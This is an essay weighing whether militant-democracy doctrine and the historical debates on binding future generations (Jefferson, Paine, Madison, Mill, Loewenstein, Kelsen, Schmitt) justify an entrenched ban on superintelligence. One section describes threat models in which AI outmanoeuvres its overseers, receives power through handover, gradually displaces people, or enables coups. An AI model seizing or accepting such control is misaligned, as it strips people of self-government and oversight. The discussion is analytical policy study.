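# Militant democracy and the case for banning superintelligence

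## The argument and its terms

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict political freedoms, before anyone has committed a crime, to stop people from using those freedoms to abolish democracy. It usually does this by banning a political party that would win an election and then end elections. The German jurist Karl Loewenstein named the doctrine in the 1930s, as fascism spread. *Democratic Self-Defense* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, links today's interest in the doctrine to the large number of countries drifting towards autocracy. Maftean (2018), in a thesis at the Central European University, includes pre-emption in the definition, meaning that the state acts against antidemocratic conduct before it succeeds.

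Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2025 several groups have called for a prohibition on building it, and the best-known reason is that it could kill everyone. Another reason starts from democracy. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warned that key decisions across global society may soon pass from humans to machines. People would then lose their self-government, meaning their continuing ability to make, enforce and revise their own collective decisions, and they might have no vote left with which to win it back. So perhaps a democracy may treat superintelligence as it treats a party that would abolish elections, and forbid it in advance. In steps, the reasoning runs:

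1. A democracy may restrict freedoms that threaten its survival.
2. Some rules are preconditions of later choice, so entrenching them protects choice.
3. Superintelligence would probably end human self-government.
4. Therefore one generation may prohibit superintelligence and entrench the prohibition.

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change lawfully. Constitutional theorists have argued for steps 1 and 2 with parties and constitutions in mind, and writers on AI have argued for step 3. Step 4 applies their work to a case the constitutional theorists did not discuss.

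### A club that votes to abolish voting

A rowing club with eighty members settles everything at an annual meeting. One year the members vote to double the subscription, hate the result, and halve it again the next. Another year they sell the club's oldest boat. They cannot get it back, but they can meet, complain and vote to save for a new one. Then a member moves that the club abolish voting and leave all future decisions to the treasurer, who is honest and good at the job. The motion passes by a show of hands, like the others. If the members regret it a year later, they will have no meeting where they can say so.

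In his Leiden doctoral thesis, *Weerbare democratie* ("Militant democracy"), Rijpkema (2015) builds a theory on this difference, taking the idea from a Dutch jurist of the 1930s. He describes democracy as a process of self-correction in which people make decisions, live with the consequences and fix what went wrong. He argues that a democracy may oppose its own abolition because that is the one decision that destroys this process, leaving the people no peaceful way to reverse it.

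Suppose the founders had written into the club's rules that no meeting may abolish meetings. The rule takes one option away from later members but keeps their others open. It is a precondition of self-government, something without which people can neither make a later collective choice nor carry it out. A rule fixing the subscription at £50 for ever would also take options away, but it would protect only the founders' view of what rowing ought to cost. An irreversible decision does not by itself undermine self-government, since members who have sold a boat for good still govern the club.

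The example is too easy in one respect. Nobody who wants to build superintelligence is moving to abolish elections. A closer parallel is a club that buys a machine to run the boathouse, then gives it the bank account and the locks because it does the work better than the committee. The annual meeting goes on. Whether the machine will act on what the meeting decides is another matter, and on the day of purchase the members could only guess. (They could at least resign from the club. Nobody can resign from a world that AI systems run.)

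### What has to be true

Step 1 covers only threats to democracy's survival, not dangers that would merely make democracy work worse. This is the existential threat condition. Under the necessity condition, the state may not impose a restriction where a milder measure would avert the danger. Both conditions depend on what counts as democracy surviving, and a broad definition is risky because the more a government includes in "democracy", the more opponents it can ban in democracy's name. Rijpkema therefore includes only regular elections in which voters judge the government, real competition between parties, and free speech. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* finds the same minimalism across recent theories and notes that it determines both when a state may step in and where it must stop.

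The guardian is the body that applies these tests to decide what threatens democracy, and that enforces the restriction. It is usually a court. *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* objects that militant democracy rests on an exclusionary elitism, and the objection seems at least as strong against a panel of experts that decides which machines the public may have.

The argument also stretches the doctrine, which deals with political freedoms and with people who want to end democracy. AI companies exercise a freedom to do research and sell products, and their leaders deny wanting to end democracy. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes the head of the AI company Anthropic calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Lovely replies that nobody voted for the project of replacing people with machines. Even if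 the denial is sincere, step 1 has to cover conduct that endangers democracy as a side effect. In a way, that should make the step easier to accept, since parliaments regularly forbid dangerous products. A parliament could outlaw superintelligence by ordinary statute without invoking militant democracy, but the doctrine starts to matter when a later majority wants to lift the ban.

At that point the defender of the ban needs step 2, which is less well supported here than in the club example. A ban on superintelligence is a technology policy that its defenders present as protection for voting. It counts as a precondition of later choice only if superintelligence and self-government cannot coexist. If people could build such a system and still overrule it, entrenching the ban would look much like fixing the subscription at £50.

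The argument therefore depends heavily on step 3, and on the words "end" and "probably" in it. "End" is a high bar. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Parliaments, for example, let central banks set interest rates but can take that power back. "Probably" conceals both a forecast and a judgement about how large a risk of irreparable loss a democracy should tolerate. Someone can think the odds are well below even and still find them too high, but the argument then needs an extra premise about precaution.

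Step 4 requires that a ban would work and that nothing milder would do. People who share the concern for human control disagree about this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), treat human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If such a limit held, a ban would fail the necessity condition. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that his colleagues have largely accepted a future in which AI takes growing control of companies and governing bodies, because they think it inevitable rather than good. Ball urged his audience to reject that consensus. If it were right, a ban would not work and would be hard to justify on any theory.

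### Three routes to disempowerment

Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to steer their societies, whether to AI systems or to a few people who control them. This could happen in at least three ways, though Step 3 is often stated as if there were only one, and a ban on superintelligence fits some of them better than others.

The most familiar scenario is loss of control to AI. A system pursues goals that nobody intended, outmanoeuvres the people and institutions that try to stop it, and from then on makes the decisions that matter. This could happen without its makers wanting it or other people seeing it coming. But control can also pass to AI by consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handover", a vision she found common among people in San Francisco's AI world, in which humanity deliberately entrusts its future to a benevolent AI. This is like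 the treasurer's motion, but for all of humanity, and of all the scenarios it is the closest to militant democracy's original concern.

A slower route is for AI to displace people from the institutions they now run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that people keep economies and states roughly in line with human interests openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being indispensable, since firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes that dependence and weakens people's influence as voters and consumers. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition drives the process, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that do not, and elections might continue while this happens.

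People could also lose power to other people. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on the subject, notes that even dictators today depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the head of an AI project, a head of state or a group of officers could seize power without their cooperation, even in an established democracy. Making the AI obedient would not prevent this, because it would be doing what its controllers ask. This is hard to reconcile with *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for stopping the development of human-level AI and superintelligence on the ground that such AI would be "power-absorbing rather than power-granting". A system cannot take power from its controllers and give them control of a country at the same time, but either outcome would end self-government.

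Two of these dangers may arrive before superintelligence does. Kulveit and colleagues say that displacement needs no sudden jump in capability, and *AI-enabled coups* focuses on systems that beat top experts in particular fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. A ban that applied only to AI better than humans at nearly everything could fail to prevent either. Its defenders would have to say that it prevents the worst danger, or else widen the ban, which would take away more freedom and need more justification.

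### Survival without self-government

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk first posted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Someone who believes this can support a ban simply because a state has an ordinary duty to keep its citizens alive, without needing a theory of democracy.

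The argument from self-government covers extinction, which would end self-government, and also futures in which everybody lives. The loss of self-government is therefore at least as likely as extinction, and perhaps much more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and allow that the latter could happen even if people survive and prosper materially. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version they call relative disempowerment, in which the economy booms and people draw comfortable incomes from capital or the state, while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions and direct a growing share of the resources. In the handover that Teslo describes, people live comfortably but no longer decide their civilisation's direction. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, uses both grounds to call for a prohibition, arguing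 that uncontrollable AI would strip all states of their sovereignty and could extinguish humanity.

A proof of safety would therefore answer only one of the two arguments. If engineers showed beyond doubt that a superintelligence would be kind, Bensinger and colleagues would lose their main reason for alarm, but the other argument would still apply because the superintelligence would still be in charge. Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Being Against Handoverism*, saying that not building superintelligent AI is the only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed.

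The argument has this reach because it rests on a contested value, that people should decide for themselves even when they decide badly. A person who cares only about how well lives go might choose the kind machine and ask why self-rule matters in such cases. An essay from Forethought, a research group, raises the related worry that AI systems could lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans. It argues that if people do hand over control, they should hand it to AIs that reflect on and revise their moral views. The essay leaves open whether people should hand over control at all, but it weakens the assumption that only human rule can correct its own mistakes. A defender of step 3 can answer that people who keep control can also revise their morals, and can consult a reflective machine without being bound by its advice.

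### Pause, conditional prohibition, permanent ban

Calls to stop superintelligence differ in when, if ever, the restriction would end. A pause halts work for a stated period and lapses unless someone renews it. A conditional prohibition lasts until stated conditions hold, so it stays in place if nobody acts. A permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it.

The best-known conditional prohibition is the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. About 68,000 people signed it, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). The objection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is also about timing, as its title shows. Such conditions suit the extinction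 argument better than the argument from self-government. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, and a large majority wanted it to govern, both of the Statement's conditions would be met and the ban would lift, even though the majority would be giving up its power to make further decisions. A strict defender of self-government would also require that people could still overrule the system and take back its powers afterwards.

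How long a ban is meant to last is separate from how hard it is to repeal. A parliament can pass a "permanent" ban by simple majority and repeal it the next year, while a conditional prohibition in a constitution might outlast several governments that dislike it. The strongest combination would be a permanent ban in an eternity clause, a constitutional provision that no amendment may lawfully remove. A ban by ordinary statute fits easily with Rijpkema's picture of self-correction, because voters who come to think it a mistake can undo it. Entrenching the ban gives up some of that ability to correct mistakes. It is usually defended as precommitment, which means binding oneself now to prevent a later choice one expects to regret. That defence suits a person better than a nation, since most of the people an entrenched ban would constrain will have had no part in passing it.

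## Whether one generation may bind the next

In 1689 the English Parliament put William and Mary on the throne and submitted to them on behalf of the people, "their heirs and posterities, for EVER". A century later Edmund Burke used those words against the French Revolution. He argued that even if the English had once had a right to choose and dismiss their rulers, they had renounced it for themselves and all their descendants.

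Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), replied that Parliament could bind only the people it represented. People who do not yet exist cannot give or withhold consent, and he called the wish to govern them from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He thought an old law stays in force because the living could repeal it and have chosen not to, but he rejected any clause that takes this power away from them.

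Paine's later *Dissertation on the First Principles of Government* holds that a law setting up hereditary rule wrongs every child alive on the day it passes, as well as the unborn. Adults hold children's political rights as guardians, Paine argued, and a guardian may not give away the ward's inheritance. On this view, posterity includes children who are already alive, even those who will be old enough to vote next year.

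### Nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson had already gone further in a letter of September 1789, at the end of his time as American minister in Paris. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it outright. Jefferson argued that if a man could pass his debts on to whoever held his land next, he could use up the produce of several generations, and the land would belong to the dead. He thought the same was true of a whole society. He also thought that nobody had asked before whether one generation may bind the next, though the historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls much of the letter commonplace and traces the theme back to the natural-law writers of the seventeenth century.

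Jefferson then worked out how long a decision could last. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die on the same day 34 years later. They could borrow for 34 years at age 21, but for only one year at age 54. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the date by which most of the adults alive at the time of a decision would be dead. Taking a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon, he supposed a society with that many births a year and the same pattern of mortality. It would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that a debt, a law or a constitution lapses after that, and that enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

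The figure depends on the death rate. In a country where most people live past eighty, the same calculation would give roughly thirty years. Paine counted how long it takes for new adults to outnumber the survivors of the old electorate, and concluded that a generation's authority lasts 14 to 21 years.

The real disagreement between Jefferson and Paine was over repeal. Jefferson rejected the argument that people who can repeal a law are as free as people whose laws expire. He granted that this would be true if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but argued that the people cannot assemble themselves, representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils and bribery corrupts them. A law that lasts until it is repealed can therefore outlive its support by many years. Jefferson's objection thus applies even to ordinary statutes, whereas Paine's applies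 only to entrenched ones.

### Madison's reply

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison calls the idea a great one but argues against most of it. A constitution that expired on a fixed date, he argues, would never acquire the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each renewal, and a failure to agree in time might leave the country with no government. If ordinary laws also expired, they would unsettle most property rights, which depend on them. As each deadline approached, owners would not know what they would still own, property would lose value, and the shrewd would profit at everyone else's expense.

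Those objections are practical, but Madison also objected on principle. He argued that the living inherit the improvements the dead made to the earth as well as the earth itself, and that accepting this benefit brings an obligation. His best example is a debt incurred to fight off an invasion, because the grandchildren would have suffered from the conquest too. He proposed that the burdens one generation passes to the next must not exceed the advantages. This seems a better defence of inherited rules than any argument from consent, although the living must judge the balance, and they may value an inheritance differently from the people who left it.

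Madison also required consent, but he thought people gave it tacitly by living under a constitution without objecting to it. He argued that majority rule itself depends on tacit consent, since nothing in nature entitles 51 people to command the other 49. They need a prior agreement that majorities shall decide, and without tacit consent, everyone who came of age would have to be asked to join it. This objection applies to Jefferson's proposal too, because his 19-year term lets a majority bind people who turn 21 the week after the vote.

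Silence, however, is evidence of agreement only if speaking up could achieve something. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, objects that people may put up with a constitution only because replacing it would be too difficult. If a bare majority can repeal a rule, its survival is fairly good evidence of what people want. Its survival is weaker evidence if repeal takes two-thirds of two successive parliaments, and almost no evidence if there is no lawful way to repeal it. Tacit consent is therefore least convincing as a defense of the most heavily entrenched rules, which most need justifying.

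### Selling oneself, and selling other people

None of this settles whether the living may use their freedom to end everybody's. John Stuart Mill considered the single person's version of that problem in *On Liberty* (1859). He notes that in most civilised countries a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void, and he defends the rule even though he opposes nearly all interference with people's choices about their own lives. We leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and because his choosing something is evidence that it suits him. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of leaving him alone. "It is not freedom", Mill writes, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Nor is his remaining a slave evidence that slavery suits him, since he cannot leave.

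The obvious political parallel is a people that votes to give up voting, but it differs from a person selling himself because voters can disagree. If 60 per cent of them hand all power to a dictator, they sell the other 40 per cent along with themselves. Mill makes a similar point early in the same book, where he complains that "self-government" hides the difference between the people who exercise power and the people subject to it. The problem gets worse as generations pass, because after a few decades nobody living under the dictatorship will have voted for it.

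A slave's contract is void because of what it does to the man who signs it, while a vote to end democracy is objectionable mostly because of what it does to people who voted no, were children, or had not been born. This difference strengthens Mill's conclusion but changes the reason for it, since Mill held that a person may do as he likes in his own concerns but not "in acting for another".

Mill's remedy is harder to apply to a whole people. The law protects someone who sells himself into slavery by refusing to enforce the contract, so he can walk away. A people that has surrendered its power has no higher court to declare the surrender void, so the protection has to come beforehand. Mill allowed governments to take precautions against crime, but he warned that this power is far easier to abuse than the power to punish.

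Mill's example of a man selling himself into slavery is unusually clear-cut, because slavery is certain to end his freedom. In the same chapter, Mill describes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is sure to collapse and there is no time to explain, an officer may pull him back. If it is merely dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him choose. That reasoning applies to a man who risks only himself, but a majority that gambles with political rights also risks the rights of the minority and of children.

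Founders who forbid the abolition of elections are also acting for later generations without asking them. They can use Mill's argument only to defend a rule that protects those generations' freedom to choose, which excludes, for example, a rule that fixes the national religion forever.

### Ulysses and his crew

Defenders of precommitment answer the charge of ruling other people by saying that a nation that binds its future binds only itself. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave this idea its best-known form in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens' song but knows it will make him swim to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an earlier political use of the story by Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command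 that breaks established law.

Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains why the story of Ulysses and the Sirens is a case of self-rule. The same man is clear-headed at first and deranged later, and he sides with his earlier judgement. The crew only carry out his precise instruction. If constitutions worked like this, a calm people would be protecting itself from its own later panic, and no one would be ruling anyone else.

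Elster came to think that he had taken the comparison more seriously than it deserved. In *Ulises revisitado*, he credits a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. He finds this extreme, but closer to the truth than the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. For example, in 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The assembly's constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing soldiers within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission, and the king had no part in making that rule. Or suppose 51 per cent of a constitutional convention favour strong property rights and expect to lose their majority. They can bind the other side and its successors by writing those rights into the constitution and requiring a 67 per cent majority to remove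 them.

Elster still allows that real self-binding happens. He counts the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90 as an example, because it created a constitutional court able to strike down parliament's own laws. But he adds that, apart from some international bodies, nothing outside a society can enforce the limits it sets on itself. People can always act outside their constitution, and binding them too tightly may provoke them to do so.

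The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took this criticism furthest. According to Kis, Waldron argues that citizens persistently disagree about justice in good faith. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one entrenched, only the number of people holding each view has changed, so the earlier majority has no right to claim that it was the nation sober and that the later one is the nation drunk. Judges also differ from Ulysses's crew because they must interpret vague principles and use their own judgement. A compulsory delay before the vote would be enough to deal with a passing panic.

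This objection seriously weakens the claim that entrenchment is self-binding. Kis accepts both of Waldron's contrasts with Ulysses but denies that they rule out precommitment. He points out that elected representatives also disagree with many of their voters and use their own judgement, so the same reasoning would rule out parliaments, which Waldron supports. Kis argues instead that people may commit themselves to a procedure because it is likelier to reach correct decisions, without supposing that anyone will go mad. This justifies some entrenched rules, but because the argument compares ways of deciding, it gives much less support to a majority that merely wants its own decision to last.

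The American constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld, in *Freedom and Time* (2001), rejected the assumption that self-government means following the will of whoever is alive now. People govern their own lives partly by making commitments and keeping them when their wishes change, and he thought a nation does the same through a written constitution that spans generations. This explains why people can feel that an old constitution is their own. But it requires treating a nation as a single agent across centuries, which Waldron's point about disagreement among citizens makes doubtful. A monk who stays in his monastery only because the gate is locked is not keeping his vow, so the analogy with personal commitment also seems to count against absolute entrenchment.

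### Rules that enable and rules that decide

Stephen Holmes's defence of precommitment does not depend on treating the nation as a single self. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks how the consent of the governed can be reconciled with a constitutional convention that pre-empted later consent. He answers that without decision rules there is no popular will to obstruct, because a crowd cannot vote until something settles who may vote and what counts as winning. Sánchez-Cuenca quotes his line that "without tying their own hands, the people will have no hands" and, drawing on Holmes, compares such rules to grammar, which English speakers do not experience as a loss of liberty. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), Holmes used the point against the comparison with Ulysses, arguing that Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas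 a people without decision rules cannot order anything.

A democracy needs some electoral system, as the grammar comparison suggests, but it does not follow that it needs its present one, or that the present one should be hard to change. Sánchez-Cuenca also notes that constitutional rules, unlike grammar, have winners and losers. People therefore always have a motive to rewrite the rules, which is his reason for making them stable, but the winners also have a motive to call their advantages essential.

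He therefore separates commitments that make democracy work from those that use democratic procedures to protect a particular outcome from later change, as when a government of religious zealots writes Sunday closing into the constitution. As with the rowing club's rules on meetings and subscriptions, the test is whether an entrenched rule keeps later decisions possible or decides a question that later people could decide for themselves. Sunday closing fails this test. Regular elections pass, and free speech mostly does too, since voters need to be able to criticise a government in order to judge it, but the exact limits on campaign spending may not. Holmes's *Can Constitutions Think?* suggests that rules should also pass if they keep the power to correct mistakes away from those who made the mistakes.

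Jefferson supplies the hardest case. He denied that any constitution could be perpetual, yet he proposed that the new French one declare void any debt that the nation could not repay within 19 years. This looks like fiscal policy, much like the balanced-budget amendments that Sánchez-Cuenca opposes. Jefferson defended it by imagining that earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest consumed the entire rent of France, and asking whether the living would have to hand over the territory. But he also said that they could refuse to pay, and if they can, they do not need the rule to stay free. A restriction on policy, whether on borrowing or on building a machine, can pass the test only if it forbids something that later people could not undo and that would take away their power to decide.

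## The 1930s dispute over tolerating democracy's enemies

In March 1933 the German parliament, the Reichstag, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliamentary approval. The deputies followed the constitution's amendment procedure and reached the required two-thirds majority, though the Communist members were under arrest or in hiding. Voters had no lawful way to reverse the decision. Jurists had been arguing since the 1920s about whether a democracy may prevent its own lawful abolition, and the vote made the question urgent.

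### Fascism as a technique

Karl Loewenstein, a liberal of Jewish descent, left Munich for the United States after the Nazis took power. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he counted twelve democracies left in Europe, one of them doubtful. He found no common cause for fascism's spread. It was spreading even in Belgium and France, which had long experience of governing themselves and no thwarted national ambitions, and even as the economic depression eased. He reasoned that fascism was either an irresistible movement of the spirit, which it would be pointless to oppose, or "only a technique for gaining and holding power". He chose the second, because Mussolini had marched on Rome before he had a programme and Franco was fighting for Spain without one.

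This inference is shaky, since a movement can have many causes and still hold beliefs, and Loewenstein himself listed ideas that fascists everywhere shared. But his argument depended on it, because he accepted that no law can suppress an idea for long. His example was Germany's ban on socialist activity from 1878 to 1890, which the Social Democrats outlived. He thought a state could block a technique, however, once it understood how the technique worked. If fascism was an idea after all, his reasoning implies that suppression would only slow it down.

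As Loewenstein described it, the fascist technique begins with a decision to obey the law. The party claims free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament, which a democracy cannot refuse without seeming to violate its own principles. Its deputies obstruct business until government stops working, then blame democracy for the chaos. The stewards at its meetings grow into a uniformed private army, which frightens peaceful citizens and binds members far more tightly than an ordinary party could. By the time the state tries to respond, fear of civil war keeps it from acting. Germany banned political uniforms for less than two months, in the spring of 1932.

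Loewenstein's second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), sorted the countermeasures of European states into fourteen kinds. He thought banning whole movements was the most effective, but many of the others targeted a single tactic. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and several other countries outlawed party uniforms, and Belgium outlawed private militias. When the Belgian fascist Léon Degrelle made a deputy from his own party resign so that he could campaign in the by-election, parliament passed a law against such by-elections. Other measures went much further. Some states punished false rumours or insults to democratic institutions, and Czechoslovakia could remove a judge for antidemocratic activity. Loewenstein wanted every threatened democracy to have a political police. He admitted that the line between slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim", but he gave no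 rule for deciding when a danger that justified banning a uniform also justified policing opinion.

### Finland, Estonia and Czechoslovakia

Loewenstein offered three countries as proof that militancy worked, including Finland and Estonia. Finland passed laws against its Communists in 1930, under pressure from the semi-fascist Lapua movement, and then used the same laws against Lapua when it attempted an armed uprising. In Estonia, President Päts used the strong powers of a new constitution against the fascists who had campaigned for it. By Loewenstein's own account, the country had been more or less a one-party state ever since, which he excused as temporary. He counted Austria as a failure because its chancellor, Dollfuss, banned Nazis and Communists, then crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution. Estonia and Austria look uncomfortably alike. Loewenstein judged them differently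 partly because of whom each ruler suppressed and partly because he trusted that Päts meant to give the power back.

Czechoslovakia was Loewenstein's best example. A law of October 1933 let the government dissolve any party it thought dangerous to the republic, with a final appeal to a court. Former supporters of the banned German Nazi party regrouped under Konrad Henlein, stayed within the law, and in 1935 won 44 seats, one fewer than the largest party. Loewenstein conceded that the law had not won their loyalty, but credited it with making them behave like an ordinary party. Within two years of his article, Germany had dismembered the country with Henlein's help. This counts only partly against Loewenstein's argument, because no law on political parties could have stopped the German army.

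He also claimed that fascism had not got out of control in any democracy that passed such laws. But most of the laws were less than four years old, and Loewenstein had observed in 1935 that democracy survived wherever people had a long tradition of governing themselves (Cliteur and Rijpkema, *The Foundations of Militant Democracy*, 2012). That tradition would explain democracy's survival in Britain or Switzerland just as well as legislation does. Finland and Czechoslovakia, both new states, are better evidence for his claim, but they are only two countries.

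Loewenstein knew that he also had to explain how a democracy could curtail free speech and assembly without destroying its own basis. He argued by analogy with war. Democracies had suspended rights to survive the First World War, with few objections, and fascism had now declared war on democracy from within. He was prepared to violate even fundamental principles to win. Cliteur and Rijpkema object that a foreign enemy stands outside the democracy, whereas a party with voters and lawful seats is part of it. Wars also end, but some citizens will always dislike democracy, so the analogy doesn't show when their rights should be restored. Any government, including a dictatorship, can claim that it must restrict rights to survive.

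### Van den Bergh's exception

George van den Bergh had already offered a better justification, in Dutch, in his September 1936 inaugural lecture as professor of constitutional law in Amsterdam. The lecture was about the democratic state and non-democratic parties. He thought it obvious that a state may act against parties that plan to break its laws. The hard case was a party that campaigns peacefully, wins a majority and amends the constitution to end democracy. Cliteur and Rijpkema point out that Loewenstein never properly separated these two cases, and that in 1938 he defined subversive movements as those prepared to use violence.

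Van den Bergh had once believed that a democracy must treat all political opinions alike. He came to make one exception, for proposals to abolish democracy, because only they would destroy democracy's ability to correct itself. Rijpkema later built this idea of self-correction into a theory.

Rijpkema, in *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein*, found a close parallel in a 1933 French work by Milan Markovitch. Markovitch held that every society needs a "law of reaction", meaning the possibility of replacing one political system with another. He would allow any lawful reaction except one that prevented all further reactions.

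The argument from irreversibility improves on the appeal to survival because it limits what the state may suppress. A later majority could reverse the nationalisation of the banks or the abolition of the monarchy, so the argument gives no grounds for suppressing a party that proposes either, however much its opponents detest it. Dictatorships do fall, so abolishing democracy is irreversible only in the sense that citizens can no longer undo it by voting. They usually have to wait for a revolt, a lost war or a ruler's change of heart.

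However, the argument explains only what is wrong with a decision, while a party ban applies to people who have merely proposed one, perhaps with three per cent of the vote. Van den Bergh also gave the point little space. Later in the lecture he argued that parties must accept certain inviolable moral and legal principles before they may take part. This idea is riskier, because whoever writes the list of principles decides who may speak. The Dutch press criticised him, and one Christian daily ran the headline "Dangerous proposition".

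### Kelsen's refusal

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen was the leading defender of the view that van den Bergh had given up. He recognized the danger, writing that democracy has to "feed its worst enemy at its own breast". But in 1932, with the German republic close to collapse, he argued that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority has stopped being one, and that its supporters must not turn to dictatorship to save it. He wrote, "One has to remain faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking." The Nazis persecuted him, but he still held this view after 1945.

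In *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, Baume and Ragazzoni (2026) trace Kelsen's rejection of militant democracy to four parts of his theory of democracy, the most fundamental of which is relativism. Kelsen thought that nobody can prove a political value to be absolutely right, so nobody is entitled to silence other people's. This argument protected opinions but not the use of force. He admitted that spreading an idea can be hard to distinguish from preparing a coup, but answered that a democracy unable to bear that risk was not worth defending. Baume and Ragazzoni doubt that the distinction between speech and action can be maintained. Relativism is also an odd basis for such a firm duty of tolerance, since a consistent relativist would have to say that nobody can prove the value of tolerance either.

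Kelsen derived majority rule from relativism. If nobody can show which law is best, the law should conflict with as few people's wills as possible, and a simple majority achieves this. Under a two-thirds rule, 60 people in a hundred may have to live with a law they want to repeal. Kelsen expected voters to be ignorant at times and did not think this mattered. His third support, compromise, is the weakest of the four. He believed that majorities naturally bargain with minorities and that bargaining softens extreme demands. Baume and Ragazzoni note that he hardly explains why a majority would restrain itself, least of all towards a religious or linguistic minority that can never outvote it. A party that sits in parliament only to wreck it also has little to offer in a bargain.

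The last support is open deliberation. Kelsen wanted every conviction to compete for public favour, partly because debate prepares the ground for compromise and partly because it lets people release political feelings that a dictatorship would suppress. Loewenstein, by contrast, thought fascists would always win a contest of emotions, so democracies had to fight them with legislation.

Kelsen's strongest claim, about defying the majority, does not cover the Nazis, the case everyone had in mind, because they never won a majority in a free election. To defend tolerating a minority party, he has to rely on relativism and open debate. Where a majority does want to end democracy, his theory supports both sides. He insisted that a minority must have a full opportunity to become the majority, which a vote to abolish elections destroys. Kelsen could grant this and still deny that anyone may overrule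 the vote, since a government that overrules its people has also ended self-government. But abolishing elections is the greater loss, because it leaves people unable to vote out their government, which they could still do if the government had only blocked the abolition. Van den Bergh seems to have the better argument when the threat is certain, but Kelsen's position grows stronger as it becomes more likely that those guarding democracy have misjudged or invented the threat.

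### Schmitt's untouchable core

The German jurist Carl Schmitt had looked for protection in the constitution itself. Article 76 of the Weimar constitution let the Reichstag amend it if two-thirds of the members were present and two-thirds of those agreed, so the votes of four-ninths of all members could be enough. Gerhard Anschütz, a leading constitutional lawyer, read the text as setting no limit on what such a majority could change. Schmitt replied in 1928 that Article 76 covered only individual provisions, and that parliament had no authority to undo the decision underlying them, the people's fundamental choice of their form of political life.

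His argument for this applies to entrenchment generally. The assembly that wrote the constitution acted by simple majority, yet required two-thirds for later changes. If it had been just another parliament, any parliament could bind its successors in the same way, which Schmitt thought absurd. He concluded that making a constitution is a different kind of act from amending one. Elster's example of a 51 per cent majority that demands 67 per cent for repeal raises the same puzzle. Schmitt's solution rather assumes that one generation can bind later ones if its act is solemn enough, which Jefferson would have disputed.

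Oddly, Loewenstein, who coined the term "militant democracy", disagreed with Schmitt. Croce shows in *Democracy* that Loewenstein sided with Anschütz in a 1931 thesis, arguing that parliament could lawfully abolish the entire constitution if it did so openly and by the required majority.

Schmitt's part in the doctrine's history worries its critics, partly because of his biography. In 1932 he argued for banning both the Nazis and the Communists, and the next year he joined the Nazis. Critics also worry because by then he had shifted from protecting democracy to protecting a conservative social order from elected majorities. He now located the constitution's core in traditional institutions such as the churches, the army and the civil service, which he wanted to put beyond parliament's reach because they kept the nation homogeneous.

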